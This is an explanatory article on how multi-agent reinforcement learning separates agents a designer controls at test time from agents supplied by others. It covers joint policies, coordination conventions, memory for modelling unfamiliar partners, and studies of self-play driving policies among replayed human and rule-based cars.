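# Internal and external agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

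## Which agents a designer controls at test time

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A carmaker could use it to train a fleet of self-driving cars, with thousands of simulated cars learning to merge, yield and queue around one another. On a real road, those cars also meet human drivers and other manufacturers' cars, whose driving the carmaker does not control. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) points out that a manufacturer cannot tell in advance whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic, and that the share might change from day to day, for instance because a competitor recalls its product.

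In *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Asher and colleagues (2019) call an agent internal if the designer controls it at test time, the period after training when the agents are used or evaluated, and external if another party supplies it then. An environment is fully internal if all its agents are internal, and partially internal if at least one is external. A designer can settle beforehand how the agents will coordinate in a fully internal environment, but has to prepare for unfamiliar agents in a partially internal one.

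### The Markov game

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The agent receives a number called a reward after each step, and during training a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase that reward. In self-play, a common form of training, agents practise with copies of themselves or with other agents from the same training run.

Researchers usually describe the shared environment as a Markov game, or stochastic game, roughly as Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer define it in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). At each step the game is in some state s, which for a crossroads might list the position and speed of every car. All the agents act at the same time, each agent i picking an action aᵢ from its own set Aᵢ (brake, hold speed, accelerate). A transition function T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) of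 each possible next state s′. A reward function Rᵢ gives agent i a reward that depends on the state, every agent's action and the next state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state and actions. A Markov game with a single agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of ordinary reinforcement learning. With several agents, the rewards may be identical, directly opposed or something in between. Each agent may see the whole state (full observability) or only part of it, such as what its own cameras pick up.

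The transition function and every agent's reward function take all the agents' actions as input, so a car's results depend on policies that its maker may have had no part in choosing.

### What control means

A designer controls an agent, in this sense, by choosing its policy. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm as controlling a set of agents if it generates their policies. This doesn't require anyone to direct the agents while they operate. A car that never contacts its maker after leaving the factory is still one of the maker's internal agents, because the maker chose its driving policy.

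Control does not guarantee a good outcome. An internal car can skid, have learned a bad policy, or be hit by a driver who ran a red light. A designer may also have considerable influence over agents it does not control. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) specifies that an agent cooperating with unfamiliar teammates may affect what they do only through their existing policies, and cannot alter those policies or their ability to learn. For example, a driver who brakes because an internal car ahead slows down is still an external agent.

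Zhou and colleagues' definition refers only to control at test time. A designer's control over a place in the environment, such as the opponent's side of a game, can differ between training and test time because different agents may fill that place before and after training ends.

| | Designer chooses the policy at test time | Another party chooses the policy at test time |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer chooses the policy in training** | Internal: warehouse robots that train together and then work together | External: a stranger takes the place of a self-play opponent |
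| **Another party chooses the policy in training** | Internal: a robot takes over a job that a person did while the other robots trained | External: an old trading program that the designer can practise with but cannot alter |

Most of the trouble comes from agents that the designer controls during training but not at test time. A program that learns a board game by self-play trains against an opponent that the designer controls completely, but in a tournament it plays somebody else's program. The self-play opponent is a stand-in for external agents the designer has not yet met, and good training results show only that the program does well against the stand-in. How well those results carry over depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the agents the program later meets. Zhou and colleagues doubt that the resemblance is close enough in driving, because cars that learned alongside one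 another may have practised with traffic that behaves quite unlike human drivers.

The old trading program in the lower right cell is adapted from an example in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010), in which an e-commerce agent has to work with older agents that nobody can change any more. Those older agents are external, but the e-commerce agent's designer may know what to expect from them, based on years of records and perhaps their source code.

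### When every agent is internal

If all n agents are internal, each sees the full state, and all earn the same reward, the designer can treat the team as a single decision-maker. At each step, this decision-maker chooses a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) from the set of all combinations, A₁ × … × Aₙ. Because the transition function already takes the joint action as input and there is only one reward to maximise, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process.

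When the discount factor γ is below 1, every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy π that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Here π is a joint policy, so π(s) = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists an action for each agent. The designer installs a copy of π in every agent. At each step, each agent observes the state, computes π(s), and takes its own action from the list. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such a team needs neither memory nor communication, because the joint policy already contains the coordination the task requires.

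The drawback of a joint policy is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Eight agents with five actions each have 5⁸ = 390,625 joint actions in every state. In a foraging game with six actions per agent, Albrecht and colleagues count 216 joint actions for three agents and 7,776 for five. They also compared central and separate learning for two agents who gather items on an 11-by-11 grid. The central learner had 36 joint actions to try in each state, while the separate learners had six actions each. The separate learners solved the task faster, although both methods eventually found the same 13-step plan. Designers therefore often train separate policies even when they control every agent, so the argument for a memoryless joint policy is more about what is possible in principle than what they usually build.

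All the agents must also hold the same joint policy. Suppose two cars meet head-on in a lane just wide enough for them to pass. They pass safely if both swerve to their own left or both swerve to their own right, so there are two optimal joint policies. If one car follows the "left" policy and the other follows the "right" policy, they collide, even though each has solved the problem correctly.

The cars lack a shared convention. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if everyone uses it. Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, studied games of this sort in which the agents share one utility function, and discussed two remedies. A designer can impose a convention, or the agents can learn one. A single designer imposes a convention just by copying the same file to every car. Two companies that each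 solve the same problem perfectly may still choose different conventions, even if both only want safe roads.

Under partial observability, the copying trick can also fail, because an agent that sees only its own surroundings cannot always work out the other entries in the list. The designer of a fully internal team still has an advantage, because they can decide beforehand how each agent will respond to each observation and what any signal between agents will mean.

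### The reduced game

Now let some of the agents be external. Write a for the internal agents' actions, b for the external agents' actions, and μ(b | s) for the probability that the external agents choose b in state s. Assume for the moment that μ never changes and depends only on the current state. The external agents then act like dice, and the designer can average over them:

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

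r′(s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

Here r(s, a, b) is an internal agent's expected reward for that combination of actions. If several external agents choose independently of one another, μ is the product of their individual policies. The new transitions T′ and rewards r′ define a reduced game in which only the internal agents choose actions. Leibo and colleagues use the same step to turn a game for N players into a game for the m players under test.

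If the internal agents see the state and share a reward, the joint-policy argument applies again inside the reduced game. Their optimal joint policy is a best response to μ, meaning it gets the most reward against those particular co-players. Because several internal agents could therefore act as one, Zhou and colleagues consider only one when they turn to external agents under full observability.

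A door that opens only when two agents push at once illustrates the dependence on μ. One agent is an insider and the other an outsider. If the outsider pushes 90% of the time, the insider's push opens the door 90% of the time. If another party supplies an outsider that pushes 20% of the time, the insider's push opens it 20% of the time, even though T is the same. Suppose the insider receives a reward of 1 whenever the door opens and a penalty of 0.5 for each push, and the door closes after every step. Pushing then yields an average reward of 0.4 per step with the first outsider and −0.3 with the second, while standing still yields 0. The insider should therefore always push in the first reduced game and never push in the second. An insider that trained with the first outsider and keeps no memory of past steps will continue pushing indefinitely when paired with the second.

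### External policies that are unknown, responsive or learning

The designer needs to know μ to compute these averages, and usually does not. Zhou and colleagues suggest looking instead for the policy with the best guaranteed result against any co-player, or the policy with the best average result over some assumed mix of co-players. In the door example, an outsider might never push, so the policy with the best guarantee is never to push either, which gains nothing even with a willing partner. If the two outsiders are assumed equally likely, a push has a 55% chance of success and an expected gain of 0.05, so the policy with the best average is to push every time, even though this wastes effort with the reluctant partner.

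Memory improves on both. Suppose the insider can learn about its partner only by pushing. After one success, the probability that it has the willing partner rises from 50% to about 82%, and the next push has a 77% chance of working. After one failure, these probabilities fall to 11% and 28%. The insider can carry on with a partner that helps and eventually give up on one that does not. How many failures it should tolerate depends on how long the two will be together. Zhou and colleagues argue that memory is useful in partially internal environments whatever the reward structure, and they tested this on rock-paper-scissors and a simulated two-lane road.

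The assumption that the external policy depends only on the current state can fail too. For example, an outsider might push only if the insider pushed on the previous step. The probability that the outsider pushes when the door is shut then depends on the insider's last action, so no single probability can be used to average over the outsider's actions. Adding the insider's last action to the state makes the outsider's policy fixed again, and the formulas work. An insider that looked only one step ahead would never start pushing, because its first push is certain to fail and gives a reward of −0.5. But every later push gives a reward of 0.5, so starting is worthwhile whenever γ is above 0.5.

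Stone and colleagues describe a richer case, from work by Stone and Kraus. A teacher and a learner take turns pulling three slot-machine arms, and the teacher wants the highest total payoff for the pair. The teacher knows the arms' average payoffs and may pull any of them. The learner can pull only the two worse arms, and it always picks whichever has paid best so far. The teacher cannot reprogram the learner, but the learner also learns from the teacher's pulls, so the teacher has to weigh pulling the best arm against pulling one that would teach the learner something.

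Enlarging the state is of limited use when the external agent is a neural network with a long memory, because the state must then include that memory, which the internal agent cannot see. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* addresses this problem by letting the learning algorithm use every agent's observations and actions, but only during training. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) defines two versions of the team's expected return, one that uses the uncontrolled agents' histories and one that does not.

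An external agent that learns is harder still to model. In principle, its learning rule can be treated as part of how it responds to history, and its current parameters could be included in the state, but another company's learning rule is rarely available. The internal agent therefore sees behavior drift over time. For example, the door that opened nine times in ten last month now opens six times in ten. Albrecht and colleagues call this non-stationarity, because the transition function appears to the internal agent to change, although only the other agents' policies have changed.

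Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, argue that standard reinforcement learning is badly suited to such settings because it improves a policy on past data, while an agent among learners should predict how the others will change. The others may also be predicting that agent, including its predictions of them, and this could go on forever. The paper also argues that an agent can use its own inclinations as evidence about others built from the same base model, since such agents tend to behave alike. Two companies could deploy agents that share a base model even though neither controls the other's. Much of the research on unfamiliar teammates avoids the problem by assuming that the uncontrolled agents follow fixed policies, as *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* does, though the designer may not know those policies.

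### Does one designer mean one reward?

Zhou and colleagues also assume that all the agents in a fully internal environment share one reward, because in realistic situations any competition would come from external agents. They allow that a training algorithm may still reward the agents differently, for example by penalising idle ones, as long as the underlying objective is common.

Internal agents are those whose policies the designer chooses, and they need not share a reward. A shared reward seems right for a warehouse operator, who owns all the robots, wants the boxes moved, and gains nothing if the robots compete for credit. But suppose a company's software drives every car in a town on behalf of different passengers, and two of them want to reach the station. The short road takes 10 minutes but has room for one car, and the long road takes 20. Both cars are internal, but the passengers'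 interests conflict. Adding up the rewards does not settle who gets the short road, since the total is 30 minutes either way, so the company has to decide whose time matters more. An economist who simulates a market of selfish traders also chooses every policy, but she wants to keep the conflict because she is studying it.

Albrecht and colleagues describe a general difficulty with treating a team as one decision-maker, which is that the designer has to turn the agents' rewards into a single number. This is trivial when the rewards are identical, and when they differ, a designer who cares about total welfare can naturally use the sum. But a designer may instead want an equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing its own policy alone, and there may be no single number whose maximisation produces one. The joint-policy argument therefore requires a common objective as well as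 common control. Many owners have such an objective, or can create one by deciding how much weight to give each agent's reward, and for them the assumption of Zhou and colleagues is harmless. But that assumption is about typical designers, and the simulated market is an exception.

External agents often share a goal with internal ones. In a search-and-rescue team, for example, people and robots have the same goal, but Zhou and colleagues class the people as external because the robots' designer does not choose how people act.

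### Ad hoc teamwork and the rival vocabularies

Cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on anything beforehand is called ad hoc teamwork, and it is a research field of its own. Stone and colleagues introduced the problem with the example of strangers helping an injured cyclist in a foreign park. The strangers share a goal, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and some have no common language. The challenge they set was to build a single agent that cooperates well under such conditions. They also proposed a way to compare two candidate agents. The experimenter removes a random member from a team that can do a task, then substitutes each candidate in turn and records the team's score. The candidate with the higher total over many tasks and teams is the better ad hoc teammate for that set of tasks and teams.

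Other groups used different names for the distinction between the designer's agents and everyone else's. The oldest pair of terms here comes from Brafman and Tennenholtz's 1996 paper, *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*. They borrowed it from control theory, where engineers separate the events they can control from those they cannot. They wanted to use the designer's agents to influence the rest.

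| Work | Designer's agents | Other agents | How many the designer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brafman and Tennenholtz | controllable | uncontrollable | some |
| Stone and colleagues | ad hoc team agent | unknown teammates | one |
| Zhou and colleagues | internal | external | some or all |
| Leibo and colleagues | focal | background | some or all |
| Mirsky and colleagues | learner | teammates | one |
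| Wang and colleagues | controlled | uncontrolled | a number that can vary |

The terms are close in meaning but not interchangeable. "Known" and "unknown" describe what the designer has learned about an agent, not whether the designer can change it; the old trading program is thoroughly known but still external. Wang and colleagues dropped that pair for this reason, noting that current methods often assume some knowledge of the supposedly unknown teammates during training. "Focal" and "background" come from evaluation, where only the focal players' rewards count toward the average score. The ad hoc teamwork papers also assume that teammates' goals are compatible with the common task, whereas an external agent may be an opponent. The survey by Mirsky and colleagues allows teammates to have their own goals as long as these do not conflict with that task, and *Learning When to Cooperate Under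 Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) finds that the great majority of existing work gives everyone the same reward.

The terms "controlled" and "uncontrolled" remain in use. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses them for teams drawn at random from a pool of controlled agents and a pool of uncontrolled ones. Each interaction begins with a new draw, so a controlled agent's teammates can change from one interaction to the next, as can the number of them that its designer supplied.

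## Rock-paper-scissors and a two-lane road: the 2019 study that named the distinction

Zhou and colleagues introduced the terms "internal" and "external" in a paper about memory. Many multi-agent algorithms use a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know when this memory helps. They argue that it helps an agent work out who it is playing with when the other agents are external.

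The 2019 study compared three ways to prepare an internal agent for an opponent that another party will supply. It uses "opponent" even when the other agent is a partner. A designer can look for a policy that is safe against every opponent, train the agent alongside a simulated opponent that is also learning, or build an agent that infers the opponent's policy during play. The main example is rock-paper-scissors, played over many rounds against the same opponent. The game has no state to track, so the only thing worth learning is how the opponent plays.

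### A policy that is safe against everybody

Write θᵣ, θₚ and θₛ for the probabilities that the internal agent plays rock, paper and scissors, and θ′ᵣ, θ′ₚ and θ′ₛ for the opponent's probabilities. A win earns 1, a loss costs 1 and a draw earns nothing. The internal agent's average reward per round is

E[R] = θᵣθ′ₛ + θₚθ′ᵣ + θₛθ′ₚ − θᵣθ′ₚ − θₚθ′ₛ − θₛθ′ᵣ

The positive terms are the ways to win and the negative terms are the ways to lose. Sorting them by the agent's own move gives

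E[R] = θᵣ(θ′ₛ − θ′ₚ) + θₚ(θ′ᵣ − θ′ₛ) + θₛ(θ′ₚ − θ′ᵣ)

so each bracket is the average reward for always playing one particular move. Against an opponent that plays 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, rock earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 a round, paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The best response is to play paper every time.

A designer who does not know the opponent's probabilities can use the policy with the best guaranteed result. Zhou and colleagues credit Littman (1994) with a method for learning it. Such a policy needs no memory, but it may have to be random. In rock-paper-scissors it plays each move a third of the time. The three brackets always add up to zero, so this even mix earns exactly 0 on average against any opponent. Any other fixed policy loses on average to some opponent. For example, an agent that plays 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors loses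 an average of 0.1 a round to an opponent that always plays paper.

The drawback is that the even mix also earns 0 against weak opponents, including the one that plays rock half the time and even one that always plays rock.

### Why co-learning goes round in circles

In co-learning, the designer trains the internal agent and a simulated opponent against each other at the same time. Self-play is one version. Each agent shifts its probabilities in the direction that raises its own reward fastest. For the internal agent, that direction is (θ′ₛ − θ′ₚ, θ′ᵣ − θ′ₛ, θ′ₚ − θ′ᵣ). The opponent uses the same formula with the internal agent's probabilities in place of its own.

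Suppose the internal agent starts at 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the opponent starts at the even mix, and each update adds a tenth of the list. The internal agent does not change at first, because every move earns 0 against the even mix. The opponent shifts toward paper, to about 32% rock, 36% paper and 31% scissors. Scissors is now the internal agent's best move, so that agent drifts from rock toward scissors. The opponent then drifts toward rock, the internal agent toward paper, and so on. Zhou and colleagues plotted both policies during training and found that they oscillated without converging.

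When an agent follows its list of brackets in tiny steps, the squared distance between its policy and the even mix changes at a rate equal to twice its current reward. One agent's reward is the other's loss, so the sum of their squared distances never changes. A pair that starts away from the even mix therefore can't settle there. With a larger step size η, the sum grows by a factor of 1 + 3η² at every update, and the pair spirals outward until some probability reaches zero.

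The policy a designer deploys then depends on where in the cycle training stopped. If training stopped at the starting policy above, an external opponent could earn 0.3 a round by playing paper. The designer could instead average the internal agent's policies over a whole cycle of tiny steps, but this average is the even mix, which earns 0.

Zhou and colleagues add that many co-learning methods cannot guarantee that an agent still does well against an opponent it faced earlier in training. They also cite work by Lowe and colleagues (2019) on agents that learned together to send messages. The messages carried information about what the senders were going to do, but the receivers did not seem to act on it. Zhou and colleagues argue that this happened because each receiver had learned a best response to its partner's usual policy, so it would adapt badly if the partner changed, even if the partner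 announced the change.

Their argument from average reward is weaker. They calculate that a co-learned policy earns 0 on average against opponents drawn evenly from all possible mixes. The calculation is correct, but those opponents average out to the even mix, so every policy without memory earns 0 against them, no matter how the designer trained it.

### Counting the opponent's moves

An agent with memory can do better. Zhou and colleagues wrote a simple rule in the form of a recurrent network. It keeps three numbers, h, one for each move, all starting at zero. After each round it updates them:

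hₜ = γhₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Here xₜ has a 1 in the place of the opponent's latest move and zeros elsewhere. The rule finds the largest of the three numbers and plays whatever beats that move. If γ is 1, h is a plain count. If γ is 0.9, a move from ten rounds ago counts only 35% as much as the latest one, which suits an opponent whose habits change. (This γ controls forgetting and has nothing to do with the discount factor on rewards.)

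Against the opponent that plays 50% rock, the rule soon settles on paper and earns 0.3 a round. Zhou and colleagues also trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning against a new, randomly chosen opponent in each episode. Within hundreds of episodes, the network earned as much as the counting rule, which they describe as statistically optimal.

The counting rule is not quite optimal. Suppose the opponent plays 40% rock, 39% scissors and 21% paper. Rock is its most common move, so an agent following the rule plays paper. Paper beats rock but loses to scissors, for an average score of 0.40 − 0.39 = 0.01 a round. Playing rock would average 0.39 − 0.21 = 0.18, because rock beats scissors and loses only to paper, the opponent's least common move.

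To fix the rule, the agent keeps the same counts but compares the differences between them. It plays rock if scissors minus paper is the largest difference, paper if rock minus scissors is, and scissors if paper minus rock is. If the opponent's probabilities stay fixed and every mix was equally likely beforehand, no rule does better on average. The agent sees the opponent's move whatever it plays, so it never has to give up reward to gather information. The insider at the door, by contrast, could learn about its partner only by pushing.

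The difference is small in practice. Once the counts are accurate, the original rule picks the wrong move against one in six possible opponents. It averages 0.417 a round over all opponents, while a best response averages 0.444. So the trained network matched a benchmark about 6% below the best possible score, but a policy with memory still beats any memoryless policy here.

A more serious problem is that the counting rule is deterministic. An opponent that knows the rule can keep the same counts, predict its next move and beat it. Suppose that when counts are tied, the rule expects rock first, then paper. The opponent plays scissors, paper and rock in that order, and repeats the sequence. It wins every round, even though it plays each move a third of the time. The counting rule loses 1 point a round, while the even mix would have lost nothing on average. An agent that exploits its opponents'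 habits has habits that can be exploited too, and researchers later took a similar approach to strong Go programs by training opponents to exploit them. A more cautious agent could cap the damage by returning to the even mix after a run of losses.

### The two-lane road

Zhou and colleagues then moved to a setting closer to driving, a grid road two lanes wide and 30 cells long. The internal car starts ten cells behind another car, and at each step each car moves forward one cell, changes lane or stays put. The internal car loses 1 point per step and 30 points per crash, so it scores higher by arriving quickly and avoiding crashes.

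The car in front belongs to one of four types, each with its own fixed probabilities. The greedy policy always tries to pass, and the conservative policy always stays behind. The adaptive policy watches the car in front, picks the type that best explains its moves so far, and passes if that type is passive or stays behind if it is aggressive.

| Driver in front | Moves forward | Changes lane | Stays put | Greedy | Conservative | Adaptive |
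|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive-fast | 90% | 10% | 0% | −29.0 | −29.0 | −29.0 |
| Passive-slow | 20% | 10% | 70% | −33.4 | −94.3 | −33.3 |
| Aggressive-fast | 30% | 70% | 0% | −660.3 | −70.1 | −70.9 |
| Aggressive-slow | 20% | 70% | 10% | −237.3 | −94.5 | −95.3 |
| Even mixture of all four | | | | −227.5 | −71.1 | −57.3 |

All three policies score −29.0 behind the passive-fast driver because 29 steps is the quickest possible trip and the internal car rarely catches up with that driver. Behind the passive-slow driver, the conservative car follows slowly for about 94 steps, while the other two policies overtake. This driver type accounts for nearly all of the adaptive car's advantage over the conservative one. With aggressive drivers, the adaptive car loses about 0.8 points because it spends time identifying the driver ahead.

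The greedy car's score of −660.3 must include around twenty crashes in a single trip, since the time penalty can explain only a small part of it. The simulation evidently lets cars keep driving after a crash, and that design choice accounts for much of the greedy car's loss. It affects the comparison between the adaptive and conservative cars much less.

The setup also made the adaptive car's task much easier. Its designers gave it the list of four driver types, with their probabilities, and the test drivers all came from that list. The types are easy to tell apart. At each step, an aggressive driver is seven times as likely as a passive one to change lanes, and a passive driver is three times as likely as an aggressive one not to. After three steps without a lane change, the evidence favours a passive driver over an aggressive one by 27 to 1, and the ten-cell gap gives the car time to observe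 those steps.

A real external driver may not match any of the four types. For example, a driver might dawdle in one lane until somebody tries to pass and then swerve across. The adaptive car would classify this driver as passive-slow and pull out to overtake. The experiment therefore supports using memory to choose among known types of driver, which is easier than handling a type nobody thought of. Worst-case reasoning would favour the conservative car, whose lowest score across the four types is −94.5, very slightly better than the adaptive car's −95.3.

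### A code that outsiders do not share

Zhou and colleagues found a different use for memory when all the agents are internal. Three agents start at the left ends of three parallel lanes and must stay in their lanes. A target appears at the right end of one lane, and the team earns a reward when an agent reaches it. Only the middle agent can see the target, but all three can see one another. They have no channel for messages, and every move uses fuel.

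All three agents could simply drive to the end of their lanes, but two of them would waste their fuel. Instead, the middle agent can signal the target's position with its first two steps:

| Target's lane | Middle agent's first two steps |
|---|---|
| Top | Right, then left |
| Middle | Right, then right again |
| Bottom | Right, then stay put |

Only the agent in the target's lane makes the trip, while the others wait and watch. If saving fuel matters more than saving time, this is better than sending every agent. The first step is the same in all three cases, so an agent needs memory to combine it with the second.

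The code is a convention, so swapping the signals for "top" and "bottom" would work just as well if every agent made the swap. Suppose another company's agent takes over the top lane and uses the swapped code. When the target is in the top lane, the middle agent moves right and then left. The newcomer reads this as "bottom" and stays where it is. The agent in the bottom lane correctly reads it as "top" and also stays, so neither reaches the target. The newcomer makes this mistake even though it remembers both steps perfectly. To learn the code, it would need to see the results of several rounds and keep its memory between them.

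An agent can also remember without a recurrent network. In another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a mover starts at position 0 and has to reach one of four targets at positions 11 to 14, moving up to five places at a time. A speaker that can see the correct target sends two signals in a row, each A or B. The mover goes to position 4 after an A or position 5 after a B. After the second signal, it moves from 4 to 7 or 8, or from 5 to 9 or 10, and a last move of four places brings it to the correct target. The mover's policy needs only its current position and the latest signal, because its position records the earlier one. Zhou and colleagues call this state-based bookkeeping, and because of it an experimenter cannot rule out memory just by removing the recurrent network.

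### Does memory help with unfamiliar partners?

In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, the successful network differed from the co-learning agent in two ways. It had memory, which the co-learning agent lacked, and it trained against a new opponent in each episode instead of a single evolving one. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of these differences in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They used Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents prepare and serve soup for a shared reward.

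The partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions when preparing ingredients and when serving, so one might be quick at preparing and slow at serving. The trained agent could not see these waiting times, but it had an extra action that told its partner which of the two jobs to do. The agent was rewarded only for soup, not for modelling its partner.

An agent with a recurrent network trained with many partners outperformed both a memoryless agent and a recurrent agent trained with a single partner. It was better at giving partners the job they were fastest at. The test used new combinations of waiting times, though two of the five values had also occurred in training.

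The researchers then trained linear classifiers to predict the partner's speeds from the network's memory. The classifiers did no better than chance at the start of an episode but improved as the agent spent more time with its partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through an episode, the rate of soup deliveries recovered in all three kitchens they tested, and the agent switched the partner's main job. About half of the agent's training episodes had included such swaps.

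This fits the prediction of Zhou and colleagues. But when Mon-Williams and colleagues trained a recurrent agent with the full range of partners and took away its ability to choose the partner's job, its memory held much less information about the partner's speeds, less even than that of the agent trained with one partner. An agent with memory and varied partners may still learn little about them if the information does not help it decide what to do.

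However, an agent does not always need influence over its partner to benefit from knowing the partner's habits. In rock-paper-scissors against a fixed opponent, the agent cannot change how the opponent plays, but the opponent's habits determine the agent's best move. The benefit seems to depend on whether different partners call for different actions. Zhou and colleagues' general claim about memory needs this condition.

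Mon-Williams and colleagues ran a harder version in which the agent could see only its own square of the kitchen, its orientation and what it was carrying. Its partners differed in how often they acted at random. The recurrent agent that had trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for the single-partner agent and 1.08 for the memoryless one. The memoryless agent's score is hard to interpret, because an agent that sees only one square needs memory for nearly everything, including knowing whether it has already filled the pot. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is better evidence about the effect of training with varied partners, since both of those agents had memory.

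All the partners in the main experiment ran the same two trained networks, one for each job, and varied only in speed. They were more varied than the four types of driver, but still a narrow sample of how another company's agent or a person might act in a kitchen.

### Self-play drivers among replayed humans

Zhou and colleagues predicted that co-learned driving policies would probably fail alongside human drivers, but they did not test this, since none of the three policies in their road experiment came from co-learning. Later researchers tested versions of the prediction, and their results depend a good deal on who drove the other cars.

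In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained cars by self-play in nine-second traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. For the test, they put one trained car into a scene where all the others replayed the movements of the original human drivers. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea on a much larger scale.

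Both studies also trained a version that stayed close to human driving. The researchers first fitted an imitation policy τ to a small sample of recorded driving. They then trained the main policy π by self-play, with a penalty for differing from τ:

D(τ‖π) = Σₐ τ(a) · log(τ(a)/π(a))

The penalty is zero if the two policies give every action the same probability, and large if π almost never does something that the imitation policy often does. The imitation policy drives poorly by itself, reaching its destination only 44% of the time in the 2024 test among replayed humans. π gets most of its driving skill from self-play, and the human data pushes it toward one of the many driving styles that would work.

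The table gives the share of test scenes in which the trained car collided with anything.

| Study | Training | Other cars ran the same policy | Other cars replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky | Self-play alone | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky | Self-play and 30 minutes of human data | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | Self-play alone | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | Self-play and 30 minutes of human data | 0.2% | 2.0% |
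| Cornelisse and colleagues | Self-play and 3 hours of human data | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The 2024 figures look like strong support for the prediction. Cars that had learned only from one another crashed three times as often among replayed human drivers as among copies of themselves. Collisions were most common where paths crossed. In the training scenes, 40% to 65% of the plain self-play cars collided when their route intersected at least one other.

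By 2026, cars trained by plain self-play collided a tenth as often among replayed humans as they had in 2024. More training is a likely reason, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different simulators. The earlier policies learned from 140 million steps in 200 scenes, while the later ones learned from 20 billion steps in many more scenes, with an explicit penalty for crashing. Much of the failure in 2024 may have come from too little training rather than from conventions unlike those of human drivers. The later cars still crashed nearly three times as often among replayed humans as among copies of themselves.

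A replayed car cannot react, so if the trained car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may hit it. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore separately counted the collisions that the trained car caused. These fell from 2.1% of scenes with self-play alone to 0.7% with 30 minutes of human data and 0.6% with three hours. The at-fault crashes were also milder, with the share involving a change in speed above 15 miles per hour dropping from 23.3% to 2.0%. The cars trained with self-play alone drove very fast and squeezed through gaps, finishing in 38 steps on average, while the cars trained with human data took 64.

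The human data had some drawbacks. With 30 minutes of it, cars left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%, which cancels out the fall in total collisions from 2.7% to 2.0%. With only ten minutes, total collisions rose to 3.9%. In the 200 most difficult scenes, cars with human data still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained cars directly among the replayed humans, without self-play. Those cars caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of the replayed scenes, the lowest rate of all, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes when every car ran the same policy. They had learned a best response to the replayed humans and did worse with copies of themselves. *SPACeR* (2025) presents a related method that takes its human-like signal from a large model of recorded driving. The paper likewise lists divergence from human behavior among the main obstacles to using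 self-play on real roads.

### Self-play drivers among rule-based cars

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars over 1.6 billion kilometres without any human driving data. Every road user ran the same neural network but had its own settings, such as vehicle size and the weight it gave to red lights. Some drivers were cautious, others tended to run the lights, and a few drove against the traffic. The researchers also made up to 5% of the drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles and had up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. No driver could see another's settings. These stand-ins for real road users were much more varied than the single simulated opponent that Zhou and colleagues had in mind.

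The abstract reports that the policy beat earlier systems in recorded real-world scenarios "amidst human drivers", but software controlled the other cars in all three benchmarks. In CARLA, a rule-based program drove them. In nuPlan and Waymax, they followed versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that accelerates a car toward a desired speed and brakes as the gap ahead closes. Recordings of human drivers supplied the starting positions and, in Waymax, the paths, but the formula set each car's speed.

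The policy did very well among these cars, none of which it had encountered in training. On nuPlan it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier system. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. It also averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents in a simulation where every car ran the trained policy with cautious settings. Because that environment is fully internal, the average is weak evidence of how the policy would drive among unfamiliar agents.

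The Waymax and nuPlan results suggest that co-learned drivers can cope with some unfamiliar drivers if the designer makes the training population varied enough. But the designers also supplied some human conventions by hand. The reward penalised running red lights and driving against the direction of the lane, and the map gave the network each lane's direction, so the car did not have to guess which side of the road other people use. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned reward terms in this system and regard that tuning as the work needed to do without human data.

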